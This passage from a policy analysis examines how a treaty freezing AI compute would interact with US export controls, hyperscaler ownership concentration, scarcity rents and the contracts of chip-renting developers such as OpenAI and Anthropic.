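American export law applies to many chips that have never been in the United States. The Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exports of sensitive commercial goods, cover American products wherever they are. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover some goods made abroad with American technology or software. If TSMC makes an Nvidia chip in Taiwan and ships it straight to Malaysia, the shipment can therefore require a US license, and so can any later resale.

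The United States would therefore arguably benefit even from chips that a treaty credits to others. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* comes close to this view. It notes that several governments are investing in their own AI infrastructure, but argues that the United States could block their access to chips if those projects threatened its dominance.

The US government's power over other countries' chip stocks comes mainly from its ability to refuse export licenses. Suppose a treaty credits a country with 1 million H100e, all in American-designed chips that last five years and wear out at a steady rate. The country would need to replace 200,000 H100e a year. If the US government refused export licenses for two years, the country would have only 600,000 H100e left, although its legal baseline would still be 1 million. American data centers could meanwhile replace every chip that failed.

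Refusing export licenses would not let the United States use any chips abroad. The US government couldn't tax a foreign company's data center in Malaysia, claim its computing time in a crisis, or send inspectors without Malaysia's consent. Export law also provides no means of turning off a chip after delivery. The government can punish an owner who breaks the rules, mostly by cutting off future supplies, but that threat is weaker against an owner who expects no more supplies anyway.

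Enforcement is also incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 AI chips in one year. The United States shares control of the supply chain with several other countries. If it used its licensing power too freely, other countries would have more reason to buy Chinese chips or develop their own.

The United States would gain something from chips credited to others, though much less than from chips at home, because it would have some influence over how long those holdings lasted and who could buy them. That influence would matter most under a treaty that freezes totals but has no rule on replacements. A treaty that required the United States to license replacements would remove much of that influence.

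### Whether a freeze would protect the American lead

Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the American lead fragile, which would be a reason to freeze it. Their model gives some idea of how much could change. It estimates the value of the same 100-megawatt data center in ten countries over 12 years, accounting for construction, chips, electricity, taxes and revenue. Each country's figure is the average of two cases, one in which the site waits for a grid connection and one in which it runs on its own gas power until it is connected.

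The United States ranks second, behind the United Arab Emirates and ahead of Finland, Canada and India. Speed explains most of the ranking. An American site takes about 24 months from approval to first operation, compared with 22 in the Emirates and 42 in Germany. Another year's delay would cost the American site $543 million and drop the United States to fifth place. Doubling the site's electricity price would cost it less, $441 million.

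The differences between these ranks are smaller than they look. The Emirates' advantage over the United States is only 3.5 percent of the site's value, less than the roughly 5.5 percent lost to a year's delay. The construction times are partly the researchers' own judgment, and the model assumes that a data center earns the same revenue everywhere. Because China isn't among the ten countries, the model offers some evidence of where American companies might build next but none on whether China will catch up. The study also argues that democracies should build faster together, so the researchers had a reason to stress what could go wrong.

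The obstacles they describe are still serious. A new power source in the United States took an average of five years to connect to the grid in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive. Many developers avoid the wait by burning gas on site, but one of the largest turbine makers says it has sold out through 2028, and on-site power is hard to provide for the biggest data centers.

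Waits for permits and grid connections vary enormously by location. Texas approved gas turbines for Stargate Abilene 11 days after the application, whereas a data center in Northern Virginia can wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Developers have kept up their pace by building where the rules are favorable. That may get harder, because legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centers, and some members of Congress want a national moratorium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that the broadest of these efforts will succeed, but they see opposition growing quickly.

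China, by contrast, has ample electricity but too few chips. It generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, and has more than enough to run every chip it can plausibly produce. A freeze on chips would therefore suit the United States in one respect, because American companies would need less new power while China could not use its spare electricity to add compute.

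Current construction doesn't point to a sharp decline in the American share, however. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, counts 15.9 gigawatts of data centers under construction in the United States, 3.2 in the Asia-Pacific region and 2.9 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The United States has 72 percent of that total, close to its estimated share of existing clusters. The count isn't limited to AI, but it fits the forecast of a 70 percent share by the end of the decade.

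If that forecast is right, a freeze would preserve about five percentage points of the US share of world compute but give up a great deal of growth. For example, if the world had 50 million H100e when the freeze began and would otherwise have reached 250 million by 2030, the freeze would leave the United States with 37.5 million and everyone else with 12.5 million, a ratio of 3 to 1. Without it, the United States would have 175 million and everyone else 75 million, or 2.3 to 1. Its relative lead would be somewhat smaller, but it would have almost five times as much compute. A government that mainly fears being overtaken might still accept the freeze as insurance against a worse outcome than the forecast, but one that mainly wants more computing power would not.

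The baseline date could change this calculation, because the United States has the most unfinished data centers. Epoch AI puts the cost of one gigawatt of computing equipment and its data center at $38 billion, including $12 billion for the land, buildings and power supply. Because the chips usually arrive last, a freeze that began just before delivery would spare the owner most of the cost but leave it with a $12 billion site and no new chips to put in it. The United States would do better with a date after its current projects open, or with a rule that also counts chips on order.

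## The five American companies that own most AI chips

The US government can tax and inspect the data centers on its soil, but the income from the chips goes to their owners. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The five are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers. A baseline that credits chips to their owners would give these companies most of the world's AI compute, and a limit would probably also raise the rent they can charge for it.

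### How much each company owns

Google had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those came from its own TPUs. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch AI's figures for the other four. The shares below assume a world total of 20 million H100e. The concentration index further on uses the last column.

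| Company | H100e, end of 2025 | Share of world compute | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5,000,000 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3,500,000 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2,500,000 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2,250,000 | 11.3% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1,000,000 | 5% | 25 |
| All five | 14,250,000 | 71.3% | 1,239 |

All Chinese companies together had bought just over 5 percent of the total through official channels, and each of the top four American companies owned at least twice that much. Without its TPUs, Google would have had little more than Oracle. The other four companies depend mostly on Nvidia. Epoch AI's figures for Meta and Microsoft are slightly too low because they leave out the chips those two companies design for themselves.

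Epoch AI first estimated the five companies' share at about two thirds, up from around 60 percent at the start of 2024. The revised figures are higher but show a similar rise. Because the world's stock grew so much in those two years, the five must have bought slightly more than 71 percent of everything added.

Three other American companies, xAI, Tesla and the cloud company CoreWeave, together had about 1.5 million H100e, which brings the American total to nearly 79 percent of world compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, use Epoch AI's new import data to report that 72 percent of the world's compute has gone to the United States since 2022. This figure is better than the older estimate of three quarters, which came from a small sample of clusters. If the 79 and 72 percent figures are both right, American companies own chips abroad that make up at least 7 percent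 of world compute, and counting chips by owner instead of location would raise the American share by that much.

Epoch AI's figures on ownership shares stop at the end of 2025. Stargate Abilene, the Oracle site in Texas, now has about as much compute as Oracle's whole fleet had then, and Colossus 2 has nearly three times as much as xAI owned in total. Epoch AI also reports that the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65 percent in a single quarter, and that their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100e. If the world adds about 33 million H100e in 2026, those TPUs would make up roughly 25 percent of the additions in an average quarter, which is close to Google's existing share.

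However, Google will no longer own all of those TPUs. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth directly from Broadcom, and Epoch AI estimates that the deliveries planned for 2026 total about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on Google's chip business, in October 2026 OpenAI said it also planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first large cloud company besides Google to offer them. The five companies probably still own around 70 percent of the world's compute, but their share may have stopped rising.

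### How Epoch AI divides the chips among owners

Nvidia made most of these chips but doesn't publish a list of buyers. Epoch AI therefore starts with its estimate of all the chips Nvidia sold and infers each buyer's share from indirect evidence.

The best evidence is what Nvidia tells investors about its largest customers. In most quarters of 2025, it said large cloud providers brought in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI takes "large cloud providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, since Meta has no cloud business. On that reading, the share of all five would have been closer to 60 percent. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia used a category that included Meta and still reported a share only slightly over 50 percent. It said other customers had led its growth.

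Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split the total among the companies. Analysts at Bloomberg put Microsoft at 19 percent of Nvidia's revenue, Meta at 9.3, Amazon at 7.5 and Google at 5.6. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Hopper chips in 2024, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Epoch AI averages the two sources. It then divides by 0.88, because about 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue that year came from data centers, so Microsoft's 19 percent of all revenue becomes just over 21 percent of data center revenue.

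These estimates mostly end in 2024, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025. Epoch AI checks the old shares against each company's capital spending (what it spends on buildings and equipment). Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about $72 billion, and Nvidia's data center revenue was roughly $200 billion. If Meta had still accounted for 11 percent of that revenue, it would have paid Nvidia about $22 billion, and Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen during an AI boom. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue to about 13 percent. It kept Microsoft at 21 percent and estimated about 9 percent each for Amazon and Google and 7 to 8 percent for Oracle.

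The check is much less informative for Google and Amazon, because both spend heavily on their own chips and Amazon also builds warehouses. It isn't conclusive for the others either, since Epoch AI's rougher model, based on capital spending alone, gave Microsoft only 18 percent and Meta 11.

A further adjustment is needed because large customers pay less per chip, which makes their share of Nvidia's chips larger than their share of its revenue. If the five companies make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, their chip count is higher than their revenue share implies by a factor of (1 − h × d) / (1 − d). With half the market and a 10 percent discount, the factor is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06.

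Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are easier to assign, at least through 2025. Each company is counted as owning all of its own chips, because neither was known to have delivered any to outside buyers. AMD's chips are harder to assign, and Epoch AI estimates Meta's share of them at 30 to 60 percent.

Epoch AI then runs the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain number from a plausible range, and reports the middle result. The range of results can be wide. The 90 percent interval for Google's TPUs runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e, a gap larger than Oracle's entire fleet. The evidence is thinnest for Oracle, with only one analyst's estimate for 2024 and little for earlier years.

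The order of the companies is more certain than their totals. Epoch AI points out that errors in the estimate of Nvidia's chip sales affect the totals for every buyer. If Nvidia sold fewer chips than estimated, Microsoft and Meta both own fewer than estimated, but Microsoft still owns more than Meta.

### How concentrated ownership is

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' percentage shares. A market with one company scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten scores 1,000. Squaring gives extra weight to large holders, so Google's quarter of world compute adds 625 points, while five companies with 5 percent each would add a total of only 125.

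The squares of the five hyperscalers' percentage shares add up to 1,239. CoreWeave, which had about 852,000 H100e, and xAI, which had about 550,000, add another 26 points. Smaller or unidentified owners, including the Chinese companies, hold the remaining 22 percent. If none of them is bigger than CoreWeave, they can add at most 93 points. The concentration index is therefore between about 1,265 and 1,360, roughly the same as for a market of seven or eight equal companies. Uncertainty about Google's TPUs could move it by about 100 points.

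Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, this is a moderately concentrated market, and the threshold for a highly concentrated one is 1,800. But the index covers all chips, and customers can rent only some of them. Suppose Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave rent out everything they own, Google rents out half, Meta rents out nothing, and many small cloud companies offer another 2 million H100e in total. The index for the rental market would then be about 1,740, just below the threshold for high concentration.

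The index also changes a great deal if the holders are countries. The United States has almost 79 percent of compute, so the index would be over 6,200. Ownership looks moderately concentrated to a customer choosing among American cloud companies, but much more concentrated to a foreign government negotiating with the country that regulates them all.

### What a limit would add to the owners' profits

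Without a limit, a cloud company can't charge far more than its costs for long, because high prices lead it and its rivals to install more chips. A limit on the world's stock would remove that check. If demand kept growing, customers would bid against one another for the same chips, and the rental price would rise above cost. The owners' costs would stay the same, so they would keep the difference, which economists call a scarcity rent.

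Suppose a company owns 1 million H100s and rents out each one 80 percent of the time, or 7,008 hours a year. The price before the limit is $2 an hour, Epoch AI's assumption for an H100 in 2025. Suppose also that this price just covers the company's costs, including a normal return on its investment, and that it rises to $3 after the limit.

| | Before the limit | Under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rental price per chip-hour | $2 | $3 |
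| Hours rented per year | 7.0 billion | 7.0 billion |
| Revenue | $14 billion | $21 billion |
| Cost, including a normal return | $14 billion | $14 billion |
| Scarcity profit | $0 | $7 billion |

The company earns an extra $7 billion a year without buying a chip or improving its service. Even without a treaty, rental prices for GPUs rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, when demand from AI developers exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI. A rise of that size would earn the company in the example an extra $4.2 billion a year.

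A limit would also save the five companies a lot of money. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that their combined capital spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. None of them can easily slow down while the others keep building. A freeze would make them all stop at once, but it would also end the growth that their investors are paying for.

The profit might not go to the owners straight away, because a customer with a long contract at $2 an hour would keep paying that rate until the contract ended. The owners' share would also depend on the form of the limit. If the treaty capped chip production and let everyone bid for the output, Nvidia and the other chipmakers could raise their prices and take much of the gain on new chips. If it capped the total stock of chips and gave each owner the right to replace its own, the owners would keep more of the gain.

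Demand might also fall for a time if the treaty banned most large training runs, as the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would. Chip owners are most likely to profit from scarcity under a treaty that limits the number of chips but not how they are used.

### What happened with free carbon permits

The European Union's carbon market shows that companies can profit from free rights to something scarce. The market, which opened in 2005, required power companies to hold a permit for every ton of carbon dioxide they emitted. Governments used a form of grandfathering, giving the companies most of their permits for free based on past emissions.

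The companies raised their electricity prices anyway, so consumers paid for permits that the companies had received for free. A company that burned coal used up permits it could have sold, and it treated the lost revenue as a cost of production. *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) estimated that between 60 and 100 percent of the permits' price was passed on in the price of electricity in Germany and the Netherlands.

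Keppler and Cruciani (2010), in *Rents in the European power sector due to carbon trading*, valued the free permits at roughly €13 billion a year from 2005 to 2007. They estimated that power companies gained considerably more than this in total, because nuclear and hydroelectric plants sold electricity at the same raised price but needed hardly any permits.

An owner of AI chips would be in a similar position. The price it had paid for a chip would no longer determine the rent it could charge, and if it used the chip itself, it would give up the rent a customer would pay. The comparison also has limits, because households can't easily stop buying electricity, while some users of AI would stop buying if prices rose, which would hold the price down.

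Such profits disappear when the limit is higher than demand. In the carbon market's first period, governments handed out more permits than companies turned out to need, and by the end of 2007 the price was close to zero. A ceiling on chips well above what people wanted to use would also have little effect on rental prices.

### Reasons the gain might be smaller

The five companies don't use all of this compute to build leading AI models. Google says that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that about half of Meta's went to systems that choose posts and advertisements. This is a good reason to doubt that a freeze would give the five control over AI development in proportion to their holdings, especially since developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent many of the chips. The five could still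 profit by renting out their chips at the higher price.

A company would gain less visibly from chips it uses itself. Meta could keep ranking posts at the old cost while a smaller social network that rents chips paid $3 an hour instead of $2. But Meta also rents computing time from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which would become more expensive, so its result would probably be the most mixed of the five.

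Competition among the five would protect customers less than it does now. Today a cloud company can win business by adding chips and charging less. Under a fixed limit, a company whose chips were all in use would gain nothing by cutting its price. The five wouldn't need to collude to earn the scarcity profit; Europe's power companies earned theirs in a market with many sellers.

Concentration could make the scarcity worse if a large owner held chips back. Suppose that all the world's compute is for rent and that every 1 percent cut in supply raises the price by 5 percent. If Google switched off a tenth of its chips, world supply would fall by 2.5 percent and the price would rise by 12.5 percent. Google would have 90 percent as much to sell at 112.5 percent of the old price, so its revenue would rise by about 1 percent. Oracle would lose almost 8 percent of its revenue by doing the same, because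 its fleet is too small to affect the price much. Google's slight gain would also disappear if customers were more sensitive to price, so withholding seems a smaller worry than the scarcity itself.

Governments could take the profit through a tax. In the hypothetical example, a tax of about $7,000 per chip each year would collect all of it. The tax wouldn't raise the rental price, because the number of chips would be fixed and customers would already be paying as much as they were willing to. If the United States imposed the tax, the money would go from American companies to the American government, and a customer in India would still pay $3 an hour.

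An auction could spread the gain more widely if the treaty's members shared the proceeds. The European Union switched to auctioning emissions permits for most of its power companies in 2013, after years of windfall profits. Auctioning the right to keep chips already in use would be difficult, because their owners bought them under the old rules and would fight it, but auctioning the right to replace them would be easier. Because an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, nearly all of the world's compute would come under the auctions within a decade. But the five companies would lose much of what makes grandfathering attractive to them, and the United States would have less reason to propose it.

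### Who counts as the owner

Several companies may have a claim to the same chips. At Stargate Abilene, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, while the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or partly own the site. OpenAI is the main customer and, as far as Epoch AI knows, has no stake in it. Epoch AI credits the chips to Oracle. A treaty that credited them to the building's owners would move about 1 million H100e from Oracle's total to Crusoe and Blue Owl, which don't appear in the ownership data.

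Leased sites are common. According to Synergy Research Group, a market research firm cited by Network World, hyperscale operators built and own 60 percent of their data center capacity, which suggests that they lease the other 40 percent. These figures cover all data centers, not only those for AI. If the treaty tied the baseline to the site, a landlord could demand a higher rent at renewal, because the tenant would lose its rights by moving. If the baseline belonged to the owner of the chips, the tenant could move them and leave the landlord with an empty building.

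Leases also affect who loses if a freeze stops a project halfway. Oracle has said it doesn't pay for its leases until the developer delivers the finished data center with its power supply. If the baseline date came before delivery, the developer and its lenders might bear some of the loss on the unfinished building, though Oracle would still lose the chips it had planned to install.

Some companies share ownership through a special purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own one project and borrow money for it. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2 and will own part of Hyperion, a data center that Meta is building. If a technology company held 20 percent of such a vehicle, investors held 80 percent, and the site had 1 million H100e, the technology company might get credit for all 1 million because it runs the site, or for only 200,000 because it owns 20 percent. If the investors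 were a foreign fund, counting strictly by owner would credit most of an American data center's chips to another country.

Lenders also have an interest in the rule. Epoch AI notes that a technology company may own a cluster but pledge it as collateral for a loan. If the company defaulted, the lender could take the chips, and the treaty would have to specify whether the lender also got the right to replace them. Once the chips were a few years old, that right could be worth more than the chips.

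Smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI, known as neoclouds, would also complicate the count. Microsoft rents chips from some of them and resells the computing time to its own customers. Epoch AI counts those chips as the neoclouds', so Microsoft sells access to more compute than its ownership figure shows. There are dozens of neoclouds, and nobody has published a full breakdown of what they own.

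CoreWeave is by far the largest, and its public accounts make its chips some of the easiest to count. Epoch AI estimates CoreWeave's fleet from the number of chips and the amount of power that the company discloses. At the end of 2025 it had about 852,000 H100e, of which about 781,000 were running and the rest were awaiting power. CoreWeave would earn the same scarcity profit per chip as Google. But it planned to double its power capacity during 2026, from 850 megawatts to 1.7 gigawatts, so a baseline set at the start of that year would have left it with only half the fleet it expected to have by the end.

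## OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers that rent their chips

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was probably using more computing power than any other AI developer, and Anthropic was probably third. They owned almost none of it. A baseline that credits chips to their owners would give the two companies very little, while one that credits chips to their users would give them about 18 percent of the computing power in use at the time.

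### How much the leading developers use

Epoch AI estimated the compute that five leading developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025. The last column assumes that 16 million H100e were running worldwide then.

| Developer | H100e used | 90% range | Main owners of the chips | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | 11% |
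| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX | 4% |
| All five | 6,127,000 | | | 38% |

OpenAI's figure is one of the firmer ones because the company published the power capacity of the data centers it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate the number of chips from this capacity. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity held the mix of chips Nvidia was selling around then. An H100 needs around 1,450 watts, including its share of the other equipment. A GB200, from the newer Blackwell generation, needs around 2,090 watts but is 2.53 times as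 fast. A megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100e of the older chips or 1,210 H100e of the newer ones, and OpenAI's mix averages roughly 900 H100e per megawatt.

OpenAI's spending gives nearly the same estimate. The company reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.64 million H100e at prices at the time.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Epoch AI relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it, since about half of its power probably went to Amazon's cheaper Trainium2 chips. Amazon's campus in Indiana supports the memo's figure, because it had about 470,000 H100e by the end of the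 year and Anthropic was probably its only or main user.

For DeepMind and Meta's lab, Epoch AI starts from the chips the parent company owns. Google had about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 69 percent were running, and DeepMind probably used 46 percent of those. Google doesn't publish DeepMind's share, which could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Epoch AI assumes Meta's lab used about half of its parent's running chips, plus a small amount of rented compute. SpaceXAI mostly used the two Colossus data centers, whose chip counts its parent has disclosed.

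The five developers' total of 6.1 million H100e was 31 percent of all the compute sold by then, or 38 percent of the 16 million H100e running. If chips took longer to install and only 12 million were running, Google and Meta would also have had fewer running chips, which would lower the five's total to about 5.6 million, or 47 percent. Epoch AI's finding that the five probably used less than half of the world's compute holds in both cases, though narrowly in the second.

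### What a baseline by owner would do to the renters

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its planned stock market listing shows that the company owns little. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. Even if all $482 million had gone to AI hardware, it would have paid for only about 20,000 H100e at Epoch AI's estimate of equipment costs, less than 2 percent of what Anthropic was using in December.

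If the treaty set baselines by who owns the chips, OpenAI and Anthropic would at first go on using the same data centers under the same contracts. But Microsoft, Amazon and the other owners would hold the right to replace those chips. DeepMind and Meta's lab would be safer because their parent companies would hold the rights, although they would still have to compete for chips with the parents' other businesses.

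SpaceX would benefit from this rule. In 2026 it began renting chips to Anthropic, Google and the startup Reflection AI while training its own Grok models. It would get credit for all the chips it owns, including those its rivals were using.

Anthropic's long contracts would give it some protection. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, sets out the terms with its three main cloud providers, and Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the updated amounts:

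| Supplier | Minimum Anthropic must spend | End of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | May 2033 |

All three agreements would outlast most of the chips now in use, so the owners would have to use some of their replacement rights to keep supplying Anthropic. But Anthropic has promised to spend a minimum number of dollars, which doesn't guarantee it a set number of chips. If an agreement let the price rise from $2 to $3 an hour, the same $110 billion would buy a third less computing time. Anthropic couldn't end the agreement over the higher price, since it can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach.

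Much of the promised capacity doesn't exist yet, and a freeze might stop suppliers from installing it. Anthropic pays as the suppliers deliver, so it would probably save the money, but it would not get the compute. It already warns in its prospectus that suppliers may deliver late, charge more or fail to deliver if they can't raise the money for chips. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, or come with rights to terminate.

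The chips Anthropic rents from SpaceX would be the easiest to lose. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which is expected in December 2026. However, either company can give 90 days' notice to end one of their two agreements after January 2027, and can do the same for the other after March. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Elon Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX also told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers because compute is scarce, or use the chips for its own models.

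### When a contract ends and nobody can build more

After a freeze, a renter that disliked its supplier's price could only try to get existing chips away from another user. Its supplier might also be a competitor. According to Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first.

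Recent short-term deals suggest what renewal might cost. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI presumes are Blackwells. If so, they equal about 280,000 H100e, and Google is paying roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than twice the price Epoch AI assumed for 2025. If Google, the largest owner of AI chips, pays this much when it needs more quickly, a developer with no chips of its own is unlikely to get better terms under a freeze.

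In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which it said cost significantly more than comparable compute under its long contracts. Its total compute and infrastructure bill was 58 cents per dollar of revenue. If that bill rose by half, it would take 87 cents. Anthropic could pass some of the increase on to customers, since AI services would also be scarce, but it would have to pay its staff and other costs from the remaining revenue.

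The renters would still have some bargaining power. Anthropic can run its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it could negotiate with many owners. Amazon would find Anthropic hard to replace. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Anthropic used 58 percent of all capacity on Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Few other companies have adapted their software to run on those chips at such a scale. SpaceX could replace a renter more easily, because almost any developer could use its Nvidia chips.

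Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, which gives them a reason not to ruin it, though a fairly weak one. Zinner reports that their agreements cap Google's stake at 14.99 percent and Amazon's at 12 percent, unless they waive the limits. If Google raised Anthropic's rent by a dollar, it would lose at most about 15 cents through its shares and keep the rest.

### What a baseline by user would do

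A baseline by user would shift bargaining power from the chips' owners to the developers. At December 2025 levels, OpenAI would have the right to use 1.74 million H100e and Anthropic 1.19 million, and each could take its rights to whichever owner offered the best price. Factories could still make replacement chips, but nobody could create more rights, so most of the profit from scarcity would go to the rights holders. If each H100e cost $2 an hour to supply and buyers would pay $3, OpenAI's rights would be worth about $15 billion a year. Under a baseline by owner, that money would go mostly to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

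The United States as a whole would gain or lose little from this choice, because OpenAI, Anthropic and nearly all of their suppliers are American. The argument would mainly be among American companies.

If a treaty gave the rights to a chip to its user, negotiators would first have to agree on who counts as the user. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't control. These chips may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, or more than 400,000 H100e, and Epoch AI probably leaves them out of OpenAI's total. Cloud companies also run Anthropic's models for customers, using around a tenth of Anthropic's compute, but Epoch AI includes those chips in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for them. This convention works for research, but if a treaty followed it, the rights to several hundred thousand H100e would depend on two companies' bookkeeping.

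Epoch AI counts all the compute available to a developer, including rented chips that sit idle. If a treaty did the same, developers would have a reason to rent more than they needed just before the baseline date, and owners would have a reason to rent out less. For instance, any chips that Anthropic was renting from SpaceX on that date could count toward Anthropic's baseline instead of SpaceX's, so SpaceX might prefer to end the agreements first. With 90 days' notice from January 2027, it could have the chips under the first agreement back by early April.

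### How far the renters have moved toward ownership

Both companies took more control of their hardware in 2026, but so far mostly by leasing it in new ways. Anthropic Direct puts Anthropic's chips in data centers that other companies run for it alone, the first of which opened in 2026. Anthropic buys some of the equipment itself and expects its capital spending to rise significantly, according to a passage of its prospectus quoted in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein 2026). Much larger sums are going into leases. By June 30, 2026, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin, and its five-year chip leases alone will cost $125.2 billion in rent.

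Anthropic may not legally own even the TPUs that Broadcom makes for it. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes reports of a separate company that would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, with financing arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, puts that company's debt at about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. A count by legal owner would assign these chips to that company, not to Google or Anthropic.

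That result would be odd, because a five-year lease covers most of a chip's useful life. A treaty could instead count a company with exclusive use of a chip for most of its life as the owner. Anthropic would then get a large baseline as the leased chips arrived. Without such a rule, the vehicle's investors would hold the right to the next set of chips, and Anthropic would have to negotiate with them when the lease ended.

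OpenAI has designed its own chip, called Jalapeño. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reports talks about installing about 300 megawatts of these chips in a data center that OpenAI will lease. If they were only as efficient as the chips OpenAI used in 2025, that would be around 270,000 H100e, or about 15 percent of what it was using then. OpenAI would presumably buy these chips, though designing a chip doesn't automatically make a company the owner of every copy.

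Meanwhile, OpenAI keeps renting. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports that it leased the data center campus in August 2026. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports that the cloud company TensorWave agreed in November to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years.

Both developers would therefore want a late baseline date. If the treaty counted by owner, a date in 2025 or 2026 would come before most of the chips they plan to buy. Much of Anthropic's capacity is still far off. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026.

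An early freeze could also leave Anthropic paying for empty data centers, because the company secures buildings before the chips to fill them. Some of its agreements for power and data centers run for 20 years.

If the treaty counted chips by user, a late date would also help these developers, because they have been growing faster than the industry. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected each to have about four times as much compute by the end of the year, for a combined total of nearly 12 million H100e. If the world's stock had reached 50 million H100e by then, their share of all compute sold would have risen from 15 percent to about 23 percent in one year.

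### Whether a baseline would entrench the leading developers

Data on compute use weaken the objection that grandfathering would lock in today's leading AI developers. About 10 million of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 were doing something other than the five leaders' work, such as ranking posts or running smaller developers' models. A new developer would need 6 percent of those chips to match SpaceXAI's compute, and a freeze on the total wouldn't prevent it from renting them.

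But a challenger would have to outbid the companies already using the chips, and the leading developers could bid too. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. The challenger would need investors willing to pay scarcity prices for years before it earned anything similar. The leaders' revenue would probably protect them more than their share of the baseline would.

A treaty that set each company's baseline by the chips it owns would entrench Google, Meta and SpaceX, which could keep their chips for their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic would remain dependent on them and on the other cloud companies, and their rapid growth would probably end. Epoch AI calculated that if the two started with 20 percent of the world's compute and grew a third faster than the rest of the industry, they would have about 80 percent within five years. Under a freeze, they could gain share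 only by taking chips from other users.

The objection is much stronger if the baseline assigns rights to the chips' users. All five leaders would then hold rights, but a company founded after the baseline date would have none, however many idle chips it could find. It would have to buy or rent rights from existing users, so its prospects would depend on whether the treaty allowed that.

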